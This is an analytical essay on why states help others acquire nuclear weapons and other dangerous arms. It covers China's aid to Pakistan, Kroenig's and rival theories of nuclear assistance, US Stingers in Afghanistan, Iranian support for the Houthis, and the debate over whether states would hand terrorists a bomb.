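In 1985 Congress passed the Pressler amendment, which let aid continue if the president certified every year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device. Reagan certified this in 1986 and again in 1987, after an American court had convicted a Pakistani agent of trying to buy supplies for the enrichment plant. The Los Angeles Times (1992) called the continuing aid an apparent violation of the law, because the State Department had known of an active weapons programme since 1983. But the law required only that Pakistan not possess a device, so a president could know about the programme and still certify. The Wilson Center's documents show that officials feared a truthful answer from Zia because it would have made certification impossible. President George H. W. Bush refused to certify in 1990, after Soviet troops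 had left Afghanistan, and the aid stopped.

Washington had other reasons to avoid a public quarrel with China. The two countries were cooperating against the Soviet Union, and American companies such as Westinghouse hoped for billions of dollars in Chinese reactor orders. A public accusation would also have exposed Pakistan's weapons work and given Congress grounds to end the Afghan supply line. McGoldrick explained the silence by saying "this is diplomacy" and that governments don't go public if they want the other side to change its behaviour.

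The United States did penalise China in private. In 1982 it refused to release American technology for a joint British and American bid to build a nuclear power station in Guangdong, in southern China. The British foreign secretary explained in a draft minute to Margaret Thatcher, *Guangdong Nuclear Power Station*, that the Americans were "still seriously concerned" about Chinese involvement in Pakistan's weapons programme. The British thought this concern unjustified and wanted the contract. Washington and Beijing signed a nuclear trade agreement in 1985, but Congress attached a condition that no American reactor could go to China until the president certified that Chinese policy met American non-proliferation law. No president did so until 1997. China's exchange with Pakistan, however, was almost complete before these restrictions began.

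### What China promised and what it did

As Khan correctly pointed out, neither China nor Pakistan had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so China had no treaty obligations when it sent the uranium. China later made nonproliferation promises, which gradually became more specific.

In January 1984 China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants. That month Premier Zhao Ziyang said at a White House banquet that China did not "help other countries develop nuclear weapons". Paul Wolfowitz, the State Department official responsible for East Asia, wrote that the statement was meant to settle concern about "past Chinese assistance to Pakistan". An American official noted in the margin of a cable that Zhao's statement did not cover future assistance. Chinese diplomats said privately that it did, but the Reagan administration never got that in writing.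 If Khan's account is true, China gave Pakistan the uranium outright a year after Zhao's statement.

China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1992, so Article I barred it from helping Pakistan's weapons programme. It had just agreed to sell Pakistan a nuclear power plant, and Washington wanted China to require "full-scope safeguards" as a condition of the sale, meaning inspections at every nuclear site in Pakistan, including the enrichment plant. Chinese officials replied, correctly, that the treaty required inspections only at the plant they were selling. A German company told the Chinese that it could not quote a price for cooling equipment for the plant, because its government would refuse an export licence without adequate inspections. It agreed to quote once the Chinese buyer said he wanted the same item for a reactor in China.

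The sale of ring magnets was a plainer breach of the treaty. In 1995 a Chinese state company sold Pakistan the magnets, which hold a centrifuge's spinning rotor in place, for a programme closed to inspectors. The National Security Archive suggests that the central government may have been unable to control every firm in a fast-growing economy, but the treaty makes the state responsible even so. In May 1996, under American pressure, China promised not to assist nuclear facilities that were closed to inspectors. A few months later American intelligence intercepted messages in which the China Nuclear Energy Industry Corporation, the company that had reportedly sold the magnets, was still making deals with the Pakistanis. It is unclear whether it delivered anything.

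President Bill Clinton certified China's record in 1997. His administration told Congress that it had "no direct evidence" of further Chinese transfers to Pakistan's uninspected programme since China's May 1996 pledge. American nuclear companies had lobbied for the decision, and some Republicans disputed it, but it fits the slow improvement in China's conduct under pressure.

In 2004 China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree to sell reactors only to countries that accept inspections at all their nuclear sites. Pakistan does not meet this condition, yet by 2022 it was running six power reactors that China had built, four at Chashma and two at Karachi. Chinese officials have argued that agreements made before 2004 exempt the sales. The IAEA inspects the reactors, so China can supply them without breaking the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The sales show that China still treats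 Pakistan as an exception.

### The design reaches Libya

Libya gave up its secret nuclear programme at the end of 2003 and handed its documents, including a weapon design, to the United States and Britain. The Arms Control Association cites reports that the design contained Chinese text and step-by-step instructions for assembling a 1960s-type bomb, in which explosives squeeze a core of highly enriched uranium. The association cautioned that there was not yet any confirmation that the design came from Pakistan. Libya told investigators that it had bought the papers from Khan's smuggling network, and American officials feared that he had shared related information with Iran.

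According to Khan, the Chinese uranium went only into two Pakistani weapons, but the design could be copied. The 1958 agreement between the United States and Britain banned retransfer in writing, but no such condition appears in the published accounts of the Chinese exchange. If China set one privately, it did not prevent retransfer. China could not easily protest in public, because it had denied for two decades that it had given Pakistan anything.

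China had itself gained from a retransfer, as the centrifuge designs that Khan brought to Beijing in 1976 belonged to his European employers. American officials knew by May 1976 that Pakistan and Libya had discussed nuclear cooperation. In November 1982 George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, told the president that Pakistan might in turn pass nuclear technology to "unstable Arab countries", but he still preferred only to warn Zia.

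## Why states help others build the bomb

The suppliers in these four cases had different motives. Khrushchev probably wanted Mao's political support, Nixon wanted better relations with France, and China wanted a counterweight to India. Political scientists have looked for a pattern behind such decisions, but until the 2000s most of them studied why states want the bomb or give it up, rather than why they help others build it.

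In *Exporting the Bomb* (2009), Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown University, asked why a state would help another country get nuclear weapons that could one day threaten the supplier. He looked only at what he calls sensitive nuclear assistance, which takes three forms: help designing and building a weapon, a significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium or plutonium, and help building a plant that can make either. Help with a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel, therefore counts, but supplying missiles, bombers, research reactors or power stations does not.

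### Kroenig's theory

Kroenig starts from the claim that the spread of nuclear weapons harms strong states more than weak ones. He counts a state as strong if it can project power over the country acquiring the weapons, meaning that it could invade that country with ground troops. The United States can project power over almost any country, but most states can do so only over their neighbours, if at all.

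In *Exporting the Bomb*, a talk on his book of the same name, Kroenig (2010) listed what a strong state loses when a weaker one gets the bomb. Invading the weaker state becomes much more dangerous, so threats to invade are less credible. A regional quarrel is more likely to pull the strong state into a nuclear crisis, and watching the new nuclear power takes up diplomats, soldiers and spies. Allies with their own weapons need the strong state's protection less. A weak state loses none of this, because it could not have invaded or protected the other country. It may gain if the new bomb restrains a stronger rival.

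Kroenig drew three predictions from this. A state is less likely to help a recipient that it could invade. It is more likely to help one with which it shares an enemy, because the recipient's weapons will limit what the enemy can do. It is less likely to help anyone if it depends on a superpower for its security, because superpowers can project force everywhere and so press other states not to supply. Argentina, an American ally, considered selling Libya reprocessing equipment in 1985 but backed out when Washington objected.

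He tested the predictions on transfers from 1951 to 2000. According to IGERT, an American graduate training programme that supported his doctoral work, the possible suppliers in his data were the nuclear powers and other states that had mastered part of the nuclear fuel process, and the possible recipients were all states without nuclear weapons. Good Authority's *Why Do States Share Nuclear Secrets?* (2008) reports that the data supported all three predictions, that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to supply, and that economic motives mattered little. The last finding went against a common view that poor states sell nuclear technology because they need the money.

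The data cover many possible transfers but very few actual ones. A companion article, *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009), lists twelve recipients, two of which had two suppliers, making fourteen supplier-recipient pairs.

| Supplier | Recipients, with the date of first help | In the Non-Proliferation Treaty at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| France | Israel (1959), Japan (1971), Pakistan (1974), Taiwan (1975), Egypt (1980) | No |
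| China | Pakistan (1981), Iran (between 1984 and 1995), Algeria (1986) | No |
| Pakistan | Iran (between 1984 and 1995), Libya (1997), North Korea (1997) | No |
| Soviet Union | China (1958) | The treaty did not exist |
| Italy | Iraq (1976) | Yes |
| West Germany | Brazil (1979) | Yes |

France, China and Pakistan account for eleven of the fourteen pairs, and the United States for none. All three suppliers were outside the treaty when they began to help, but this doesn't show that the treaty restrained its members, since a government that wants to give such help has a good reason not to sign.

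Italy and West Germany fit the theory badly. Both relied on American protection, which should have made them cautious, and neither had an obvious enemy in common with its customer. They probably sold industrial plant for ordinary commercial reasons, and France may have had similar reasons for its sale to Japan. Economic motives may explain several of the fourteen pairs even if they add little explanatory power across the whole data set.

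Reviewing *Exporting the Bomb* in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, George Michael of the US Air Force's Counterproliferation Center also argued that Kroenig underrated money as a motive, citing North Korea's help to Syria and Russia's help to Iran. Kroenig does not count reactors as sensitive help, and he found no firm evidence that North Korea gave Syria anything more sensitive. His definition therefore leaves out some of the sales in which money probably mattered most.

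Michael's other example was Abdul Qadeer Khan's network, which he thought was held together by money. Kroenig treats Khan's sales to Iran, Libya and North Korea as Pakistani policy, because heads of state and army chiefs supported them. If Khan had acted alone, as Pakistan's government claimed, three of the fourteen pairs would be private smuggling and drop out of the data. In a debate hosted by Carnegie (2010), Kroenig spoke about states, while David Albright, a specialist on nuclear smuggling, stressed the firms and networks that sell parts.

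### France and Israel

Kroenig's main example is French help to Israel. In 1956 Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt after its president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the Suez Canal, and American pressure forced them to withdraw. Nasser was also helping rebels fighting French rule in Algeria, and he led the Arab states opposed to Israel.

In 1958 Israel's nuclear programme consisted of an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor at Nahal Soreq. By 1965 France had built a large reactor and an underground reprocessing plant at Dimona, in the Negev desert, and had given Israel a weapon design. France had also trained Israeli scientists and let Israeli observers attend its nuclear tests. Historians generally believe Israel assembled its first weapon by 1967.

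France and Israel clearly shared an enemy in Nasser's Egypt. Leon Sigal, reviewing Kroenig's book in Pacific Affairs, also accepts that the Suez crisis showed how far France's ability to project power had declined. France could not easily act against Nasser itself, so an Israeli bomb would restrain Egypt without limiting France's own freedom to act.

France's resistance to American pressure is harder to explain. According to Michael, a nuclear-armed France was not vulnerable to pressure from a superpower. But France first tested a bomb in February 1960, after the help had started, and it was a NATO member under American protection throughout. It had also given way to Washington over Suez. Suez may have convinced French leaders to rely less on the United States, which would have made them more willing to defy it but no less vulnerable to its pressure.

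American pressure was also not very strong. Kroenig writes that by the time American intelligence understood the extent of the Israeli programme, Washington had few options left. Sigal replies that Washington had detected the project by early 1958 and said so publicly in December 1960. President Kennedy warned Israel that American support was at risk unless he could verify that Dimona was peaceful. He then settled for occasional one-day visits under Israeli control, during which inspectors never found the reprocessing plant, and President Johnson declined to do more. The case supports the prediction about a shared enemy much better than the one about superpower pressure, since Washington applied that pressure gently and mostly to the recipient.

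### How the four cases fit

Only two of the four cases in the previous sections appear in Kroenig's data, because he counts only help to states without nuclear weapons. American help to Britain began in 1958, after its first test in 1952, and help to France began in 1970, after its first test in 1960. According to Sigal, Kroenig also excluded these two cases because the help covered only delivery vehicles. That is roughly true of France, leaving aside the disputed negative guidance on warheads, but Britain received American warhead designs and tonnes of highly enriched uranium, so only the timing can justify excluding it.

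It is reasonable to distinguish help given before a state has the bomb from help given after. Once a state has the bomb, its strong friends have already lost most of what Kroenig says they lose, so further help does them little more harm. Congress acted on similar reasoning in 1958 when it limited the sharing of warhead secrets to allies that had made "substantial progress" on their own. American policy toward allies before they had tested a bomb also fits the theory. Washington tried in 1949 to persuade Britain to accept a smaller programme, and it refused to help France before the French test.

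But the theory doesn't explain why Washington helped Britain and then refused France for a decade after France, too, had tested. Kennedy refused for political reasons involving West Germany. Sigal also asks about the British and French scientists on the Manhattan Project. They helped a country that did not yet have the bomb, but they did so before Kroenig's data begin.

Kroenig later tested his theory against the simpler idea that governments object less when friendly countries get the bomb. The cases here give some support to both. Kennedy opposed an independent French force even though France was an ally, as Kroenig would expect, but American officials tolerated Pakistan's bomb while they needed its help in Afghanistan. Sigal thinks the American record is too mixed to support Kroenig's claim that states able to project power "fiercely" opposed proliferation.

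The Soviet Union's help to China is the one clear exception in Kroenig's data, because a superpower helped a neighbour it could have invaded. He attributes it to their common enemy, arguing that after the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958 Moscow feared an American attack on China and wanted to strengthen China's defences. According to Sigal, Kroenig also considers the help grudging and thinks it came only after Beijing complained of weak Soviet support in the crisis.

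The dates don't support this, because Moscow had promised the sample bomb and the enrichment plant ten months before the crisis began, and the crisis seems to have made Khrushchev less willing to hand over the bomb. Kroenig also counts parts for a plutonium reprocessing plant as Soviet aid, but Shen and Xia found that China received nothing for such a plant. Kroenig's theory explains why the help ended better than why it began. Soviet leaders came to see a Chinese bomb as a danger to themselves, and by the late 1960s they were considering an attack on China's nuclear sites.

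China's help to Pakistan fits Kroenig's theory best. The two countries shared an enemy in India, China was unlikely ever to invade Pakistan, and no superpower protected China. But Khan also offered China European centrifuge technology in return, which was neither a purely strategic benefit nor a cash payment. Sigal notes that China became more restrained as its ability to project power grew, as Kroenig's theory would predict. American pressure over the ring magnets and reactor sales in the 1990s also explains the change, and the two explanations are hard to separate.

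### Other explanations

In *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing*, Jeff Colgan and Nicholas Miller argue that Washington and Moscow gave up secrecy in the 1950s and began to share nuclear technology abroad because they were competing as leaders of rival hierarchies. Each hierarchy was a group of weaker states that accepted a superpower's leadership, and each superpower had to compete with the other to hold its group together. Colgan and Miller write that the rivals affected each other through "competitive shaming, outbidding, and inter-hierarchy cooperation". If one superpower shares technology with its partners, the other looks selfish until it does the same, and it may have to offer more. Once both are sharing, they have a common interest in rules, such as inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

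The Soviet record contains good evidence for this. Kurchatov proposed the first help for China as an answer to American cooperation with Western Europe, and Moscow later cited its test-ban talks with the West when it withheld the sample bomb. Competition and then cooperation with the West can therefore explain why the Soviet programme began and ended, so it need not be treated as an exception. But most of what the superpowers shared in the 1950s was civilian, and the United States did not respond to Soviet weapons help for China by helping France build weapons.

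In his dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, Matthew Fuhrmann found that suppliers use civilian nuclear cooperation much as Kroenig says they use sensitive help, to strengthen allies and the enemies of their enemies. More worryingly, he found that recipients were more likely to start weapons programmes and to get the bomb. A civilian programme trains scientists and creates a government agency with an interest in further nuclear work, so a supplier can spread the bomb without meaning to. In *Iran's Nuclear Program*, Fuhrmann gives the example of Iran, where Washington was an early supplier.

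Kroenig, by contrast, found that foreign help with reactors went with a lower risk of getting the bomb, significantly so in some versions of his model. He suggests that states may be giving up weapons in return for civilian technology, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty intended. *Supply to Deny* argues that nuclear supply has strengthened efforts against proliferation, and Miller argued in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that people overstate the danger of civilian programmes. China's case partly supports Fuhrmann, since the training it received for peaceful research also served its weapons programme. But China had already decided that it wanted the bomb, so it is a poor test of whether civilian help makes states want one.

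Eliza Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, returns to commerce as the main explanation. She divides states into suppliers, buyers and "thwarters", the great powers that try to stop the spread. Suppliers want market share, and each sale one makes is a sale the others lose. A buyer with several suppliers to choose from can get lower prices, better equipment and looser conditions, because a strict supplier risks losing the contract. The great powers can end this bidding by forming a cartel whose members refuse to sell enrichment or reprocessing plants except in special circumstances and insist on inspections for everything else.

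Great powers find it easier to run a cartel to restrict nuclear exports when there are few of them and their rivalry is mild. Gheorghe therefore expected rapid proliferation early in the Cold War, less after the United States and the Soviet Union began to cooperate on export rules in 1975, and almost none once the United States was the only superpower. She traced the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants. Of the ten states that have built nuclear weapons, seven did so by 1974, two between 1975 and 1990, and one after 1990.

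The pattern fits Gheorghe's theory, but it is weaker than it looks. The first seven states to get the bomb include the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which had all tested one by 1952, and she dates the open nuclear market to the 1950s. Without those three, four states got the bomb in roughly the first twenty years of that market and two in the next sixteen. That is a modest decline from very small numbers, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect at about the same time as the cartel. Still, her account explains the sales by Italy and West Germany better than Kroenig's does. It also implies that the conditions that once helped buyers are returning as several great powers compete again, a point made in the publisher's description of her later book, *Market of Doom*.

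Suppliers may also help in order to learn about the recipient's programme. *Scientific intelligence, nuclear assistance, and bargaining* presents a formal model in which help speeds up the programme but also reveals how competent the recipient's scientists are. Knowing this helps the supplier judge what to offer in return for restraint, so it will sometimes accept a faster programme to find out. American officials made a similar exchange when they held safety talks with France in the hope of learning about its arsenal, though France already had the bomb.

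### Whether the help works

Kroenig's second finding is that a country that had received sensitive nuclear assistance was about eight times as likely to get the bomb in a given year as a similar country that had not. *Importing the Bomb* bases this on a hazard model, which estimates the risk each year that a country without nuclear weapons will get them, using data on 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. The coefficient for assistance was 2.093, which multiplies the risk by *e*^2.093, or about 8.1, and Kroenig reports this as an increase of 711 per cent. Among the 18 countries that had weapons programmes, the risk for recipients was a little over four times as high, an increase of 338 per cent.

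These estimates are very imprecise. The standard errors imply that the true multiple could be anything from about 2 to 28 in the full data, and from about 1.1 to 17 among countries with programmes. Only nine states got the bomb in the period, and only three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, had received sensitive help. The result holds if any one of the three is left out, but disappears if any two are. Kroenig acknowledges this in a note and says it is unsurprising, because only one successful recipient is then left.

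Suppliers also choose whom to help. France helped Israel because Israel wanted a bomb, so some of the difference between recipients and other states may come from how much the recipients already wanted one. Kroenig tried to correct for this by comparing recipients with the most similar countries that had received nothing, matched on wealth, industry, alliances, rivalries and political system. The estimated effect grew to more than 1,200 per cent, but the matching didn't include any measure of how much a government wanted nuclear weapons. His comparison among countries with weapons programmes addresses the problem better and gives the smallest effect.

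The political scientist Alexander Montgomery doubts that help achieves so much. In 2005 he argued that recipients without practical experience will still struggle, because much of the knowledge needed to make a bomb is tacit, meaning that people learn it through practice and cannot pass it on in a blueprint. His later chapter "Stop Helping Me" is about help that impedes a programme. Kroenig agrees that tacit knowledge is important but thinks suppliers can transfer it by sending their own engineers. He cites the Chinese technicians who stayed in Pakistan until its enrichment plant was fully working.

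The record gives Montgomery a fair amount of support. Nine of the twelve recipients had not built a bomb by 2000, though some of them, such as Japan, were not trying to, and one, North Korea, tested a bomb in 2006. Libya never built one, despite help from Khan's network. Kroenig cites Egypt as a country that failed because it couldn't find a supplier, yet he also lists French help to Egypt with reprocessing from 1980. Help that ends suddenly can also slow a programme, as happened with the Chinese projects that depended on Soviet equipment.

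Industrial capacity seems to matter more than foreign help. In Kroenig's model, a country that made its own steel and could generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity was about thirty times as likely to get the bomb as a country below that level. Foreign help can save years for a country with the engineers and factories to use it, but may achieve little elsewhere.

### When suppliers help

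These findings rest on a small number of transfers, and each finding has exceptions. The following conditions make a state more likely to help a partner obtain a dangerous capability, nuclear or not, while trying to deny it to others.

- **A shared enemy.** The supplier expects the capability to restrain a common rival. This condition has the most support, and all four cases meet it, as does French help to Israel.
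- **Little need to coerce the recipient.** The supplier does not expect to fight or threaten the recipient, so it gives up little by making the recipient stronger. Suppliers can misjudge this, as Khrushchev did.
- **Weak outside pressure.** No stronger state can punish the supplier, or the stronger state has more urgent business. Washington opposed Chinese help to Pakistan but needed both countries against the Soviet Union.
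- **Competition.** A rival power is sharing similar technology with its own partners, or the recipient could buy from someone else. An agreement among the main suppliers weakens this pressure.
- **A recipient that already has the capability or is close to it.** Refusal would then prevent little, while help may bring influence. The United States helped Britain and France on this basis.

Money alone better explains why states sell equipment with a plausible civilian use than why they give away weapon designs or material. A supplier that wants lasting influence has reason to prefer help it can later withhold, such as servicing, or advice given a little at a time.

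## Weapons that states give to armed groups, and weapons they withhold

The recipients in the cases so far were all states, but governments also arm groups that are not states, sometimes with weapons they would fight to keep from other groups. The United States gave Afghan fighters guided anti-aircraft missiles in the 1980s, and Iran has armed the Houthis in Yemen with missiles and drones. No government is known to have given an armed group a nuclear weapon.

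### Stingers for Afghan fighters

The United States armed the Afghan resistance, the mujahideen, through Pakistan, and at first it sent only weapons from other countries, which helped to hide its role. In 1986 the Reagan administration decided to send the Stinger, an American missile that one person can fire from the shoulder at a helicopter or a low-flying plane. Anyone who found a used launcher would know which country had supplied it, so the decision gave up most of the secrecy.

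Critics warned at the time that the missiles might one day threaten Americans. The Los Angeles Times' *Troops Could Face Missiles U.S. Sent Afghanistan in ‘80s* quotes Senator Dennis DeConcini's warning that an anti-American guerrilla could use one to turn an American aircraft "into a bright orange inferno."

Many former Cold War hawks believe that the Stinger missile drove the Soviet army out of Afghanistan in 1989, but this is still disputed, according to The Diplomat's *Afghanistan and The Stinger Myth* (2015). The political scientist Alan Kuperman argues that the missile's effect was brief. Within months, Soviet crews were using flares and exhaust baffles to confuse it and flying at night or close to the ground. By 1988 the mujahideen had almost stopped firing Stingers. If he is right, the missiles gave Washington a brief military advantage but stayed dangerous for much longer.

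After the Soviet withdrawal, the CIA tried to buy the Stinger missiles back. It had no other way to recover them, since the fighters needed no American code or servicing to use them. The programme was secret, and published figures for the missiles sent and recovered differ widely, but it clearly fell short. In 2001, as American helicopters prepared to carry special forces into Afghanistan, US intelligence estimated that the Taliban, a movement that did not exist when Washington sent the missiles, had about 100 of them. There is no confirmed case of a Stinger bringing down an American aircraft in that invasion.

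At home, the United States has treated attempts to get such missiles as terrorism. The Federation of American Scientists' *Latest Missile Plot had Little Chance of Success* describes several undercover operations since the 1980s against people trying to smuggle, buy or use them. In one, the FBI arrested four men on charges of plotting to shoot down a military cargo plane at Newburgh, New York, with a Stinger.

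### Iranian weapons for the Houthis

The Houthis are an armed movement that seized Yemen's capital, Sana'a, in 2014 and now governs much of the country. The UN Security Council imposed an arms embargo on them in April 2015. Iran says it supports them politically but denies helping them get weapons.

UN investigators have gathered evidence against that denial. According to The Jordan Times' *UN panel finds further evidence of Iran link to Yemen missiles* (2018), the panel that monitors the embargo believed that Iran had transferred short-range ballistic missiles to Yemen after 2015. A later panel report, covered in TRENDS MENA's *Houthi rebels continue violating Yemen arms embargo*, did not confirm Iran's direct involvement in the violations. In June 2025 Yemeni government forces stopped a dhow sailing from Djibouti with more than 750 tons of ammunition and equipment for the Houthis. The UN's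 *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (2025) lists cruise, anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles with features like those of Iranian models, along with manuals in Farsi and Iranian police DNA kits.

The panel had no arms expert when it wrote this and had not yet inspected the cargo. The seizure is therefore stronger evidence of who made the weapons than of who sent them, though private smugglers would have trouble getting so many advanced missiles without official help.

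The Houthis have used their weapons far beyond Yemen. Their leader claimed more than 1,679 attacks with missiles, drones and boats between November 2023 and July 2025. The panel verified at least 25 attacks on merchant ships after September 2024, including two in July 2025 that sank the *Magic Seas* and *Eternity C*. It also reported that traffic through the Suez Canal had fallen by 70 per cent.

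Iran's supplies now matter less than they did, because the Houthis could still make drones if Iran stopped sending missiles. The panel's latest report, as i24NEWS (2026) describes it, finds that Houthi weapons production has grown markedly since 2018 and 2019. The group combines imported parts with local manufacture to build drones, ballistic missiles and cruise missiles. Many of the parts are ordinary commercial goods, often Chinese. Business Today's *How Chinese parts are helping Houthis build weapons inside Yemen* traces some of them to suppliers in Guangzhou.

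The Houthis have also become suppliers. The UN panel reported that they sell weapons to Al-Shabaab, the Somali branch of al-Qaeda, and train its members to make bombs and adapt drones. A Somali man who confessed to acting as a go-between named two Houthi engineers who had travelled to Somalia to teach, and said he had helped nearly 400 Somalis travel to Yemen for training. Much of this information comes from Somali and Yemeni officials, who have reason to stress the link, but Somali forces have also seized drones and explosives on their way from Yemen.

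The war in Yemen resumed in July 2026 after a truce of several years collapsed, according to the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô (2026). That month the American representative told the Security Council that an Iranian flight on 3 July had carried members of Iran's Revolutionary Guards to Yemen, including drone and missile specialists, according to the Greek news site sofokleous10.gr (2026). In September the Houthis captured the port of Mokha and with it the rest of Yemen's Red Sea coast. They also fired missiles and drones at Saudi airports and the oil installations at Yanbu.

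### Who counts as a terrorist

The United States lists the Houthis as a foreign terrorist organisation. From 2022 the Security Council's sanctions resolutions on Yemen also called them a "terrorist group", but the resolution adopted by consensus on 12 November 2026 did not. Arab News' *UN Security Council unanimously agrees moves to halt Houthi drone and missile* reports that Britain tried to restore the term and gave up when Russia objected that it would hinder political talks. Bahrain tried again with American support and also failed. China, Russia and the Council's African members had a passage about Houthi links with Al-Shabaab removed. Yemen's ambassador regretted that the Council could not agree on "naming things with their names."

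The United States has also applied such labels selectively. In *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism*, Robert Litwak describes "rogue state" as an American political concept with no basis in international law, which successive administrations applied to some hostile states and not others. He also writes that Pakistan uses terrorism as an instrument of state policy. The United States nevertheless named Pakistan a major non-NATO ally during the scandal over Abdul Qadeer Khan's sales of nuclear technology.

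A promise between rivals to keep weapons from terrorists is weak if it doesn't say who the terrorists are, because each government can arm its own proxies, call them something else and consider the promise kept. Resolution 1540 avoids this problem by covering every non-state actor, but it does not apply to ordinary missiles and drones, so governments have to bargain over those one group at a time.

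The Yemen sanctions suggest that such bargaining can succeed even when states disagree about whether to call a group terrorist. The same resolution that left out "terrorist group" condemned the Houthis' attacks on Saudi Arabia and began a process to cut off the parts and chemicals they use to make weapons. Russia could accept limits on the Houthis without accepting the American description of them. But the Council still has to agree on the list of parts by 11 January 2027, and China pushed back against the list with Russian support. The arms embargo has been in force for eleven years without stopping the supply of weapons.

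### Why no state has given a group the bomb

In *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press make the most developed argument that states will not arm terrorists with nuclear weapons. They were responding to the fear that a hostile government might secretly give a terrorist group a nuclear bomb to attack the United States, which had helped to justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

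They argue that a leader who did not care about retaliation could attack directly, with missiles or special forces, and would not need to trust outsiders with such an important mission. Using a terrorist group makes sense only if the state can stay anonymous. For that, investigators would have to fail to identify the group or fail to connect it to the state.

Lieber and Press used records of conventional attacks in the Global Terrorism Database to estimate how often investigators identify the group responsible. The data covered more than 18,000 attacks from 1998 to 2008, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism*. Investigators had attributed about 40 per cent of attacks that killed four people or fewer, but 73 per cent of those that killed more than 100. For attacks that killed at least ten people in the United States or on the territory of a major ally, the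 figure was 97 per cent (36 of 37). That sample is small, but the rate would still have been above 90 per cent with two more unsolved cases.

There are no comparable statistics for tracing a group to its sponsor, so this part of the argument rests on reasoning. A government would give a bomb only to a capable group it had trusted for years. Few such groups exist, and most of them have only one or two sponsors. In the Belfer Center's *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, Lieber and Press point out that Pakistan would hardly entrust its future to Hezbollah, which Iran sponsors. Of the countries that sponsored terrorism in 2013, they counted only Pakistan as having nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. They conclude that giving terrorists a bomb would be as suicidal as using it directly.

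The figures support the first half of the argument better than the second. They may also overstate how easy it would be to find a group that wanted to hide, because terrorists often claim responsibility for their attacks, while a group with a state's bomb would have a strong reason not to. When a reader of *The Sham of All Fears* (2013), a summary of the article, raised a similar question, Press replied that the United States had firmly attributed the 11 September 2001 attacks to al-Qaeda well before the group claimed them. He and Lieber also think the usual debate concentrates too much on nuclear forensics, the laboratory work of matching bomb material to its source. In their view, intercepted calls, informers and pressure on other governments solve most cases.

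The Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI 2007) had been less confident, judging it uncertain whether tracing anonymous nuclear attacks to their source could deter them. It advised Washington to keep its threats broad and ambiguous.

The Cold War record fits Lieber and Press's conclusion. American intelligence agencies worried in the 1950s and 1960s that the Soviet Union or China might smuggle a bomb into the United States, but Litwak finds no sign in the available evidence that either government seriously considered it.

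### Denial, theft and sympathisers

The same reader asked Press whether a government could admit that the bomb was its own but blame rogue officers. Press predicted that Iran's supreme leader would hang an adviser who proposed this plan on the theory that the Americans and Israelis would hold back out of fairness.

That argument is persuasive for an attack that destroyed a city. But the same excuse worked for Pakistan after Khan's sales, when the transfers were only a step towards a bomb and nobody had died. Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, also raises Khan as a difficulty, because Lieber and Press assume that a state would supply the material, not a single well-placed person.

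Another critic, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, accepts the argument about deliberate gifts in *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013), but considers theft a much more realistic danger. The world then had about 1.39 million kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and the loss of the small amount needed for a crude weapon might not show up in the accounts. The data in *Atoms for Terror* (2013), on incidents between 1992 and 2006, support the view that the risk of nuclear and radiological terrorism grows with the size of a country's nuclear programme.

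Threatening to punish countries for nuclear thefts does little to prevent them and may make the problem worse. Michael Levi (2008), in *Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism*, considered proposals to retaliate against any country whose poor security let terrorists obtain a weapon. He argued that a government that expected punishment would have a reason to hide a theft, so nobody else would help find the missing material. It would also be less willing to accept American help guarding its stockpile. He added that nobody would believe an American threat to attack Russia over a theft. Levi made an exception for North Korea, which had already sold missiles and helped Syria build a reactor. He thought it was the only nuclear state whose leaders might pass material to terrorists if they did not fear retaliation.

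Pakistan faces a further danger from sympathisers inside its nuclear establishment, which Litwak says radical Islamists have tried to infiltrate. An insider who wanted terrorists to have a bomb would not weigh the risk to his country as a head of state would. Press accepts that a weapon might reach a rogue commander if a government collapsed, but treats that as a separate problem from deliberate transfer. This limit on his argument is fair but large, because Lieber and Press explain why a government in full control of its weapons would keep them from terrorists, and several of the governments people worry about are not in full control.

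### What decides which weapons a group receives

Leah complained that Lieber and Press never asked what determines the kind of weapon a state will give an armed group. The two conventional cases suggest an answer when compared with nuclear weapons.

| | Stingers for Afghan fighters | Iranian weapons for the Houthis | A nuclear weapon for any group |
|---|---|---|---|
| What one weapon can destroy | An aircraft | A ship or a building | A city |
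| Whether the victim can trace it | Yes, the missile was recognisably American | Largely, though Iran denies it | Probably |
| Risk to the supplier | The missiles reached the Taliban | Low so far, but the Houthis pass weapons on | Possible destruction |
| Whether the supplier can get it back | Only by paying, and only in part | No, and the Houthis now make their own | No |

The ability to trace a weapon does not by itself deter its supplier. Washington sent an unmistakably American missile, and Iran kept its links with the Houthis after the UN had published evidence against it. Both could expect a limited response from the victim to any one attack, because the damage was limited. Traceability becomes a strong deterrent when the weapon is so destructive that the victim would have to retaliate on a scale the supplier could not survive.

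Suppliers seem to give less weight to the danger that a weapon will be used against them. DeConcini warned publicly of this danger in 1986, but the United States still supplied the Stingers. Iran also has some reason to worry. The panel reported that the Houthis were training members of al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch, and Somali officials spoke of Houthi contacts with Islamic State, whose members have carried out bombings in Iran. When a government decides to help a proxy, such risks are distant and uncertain, while the enemy it wants to hurt is already active.

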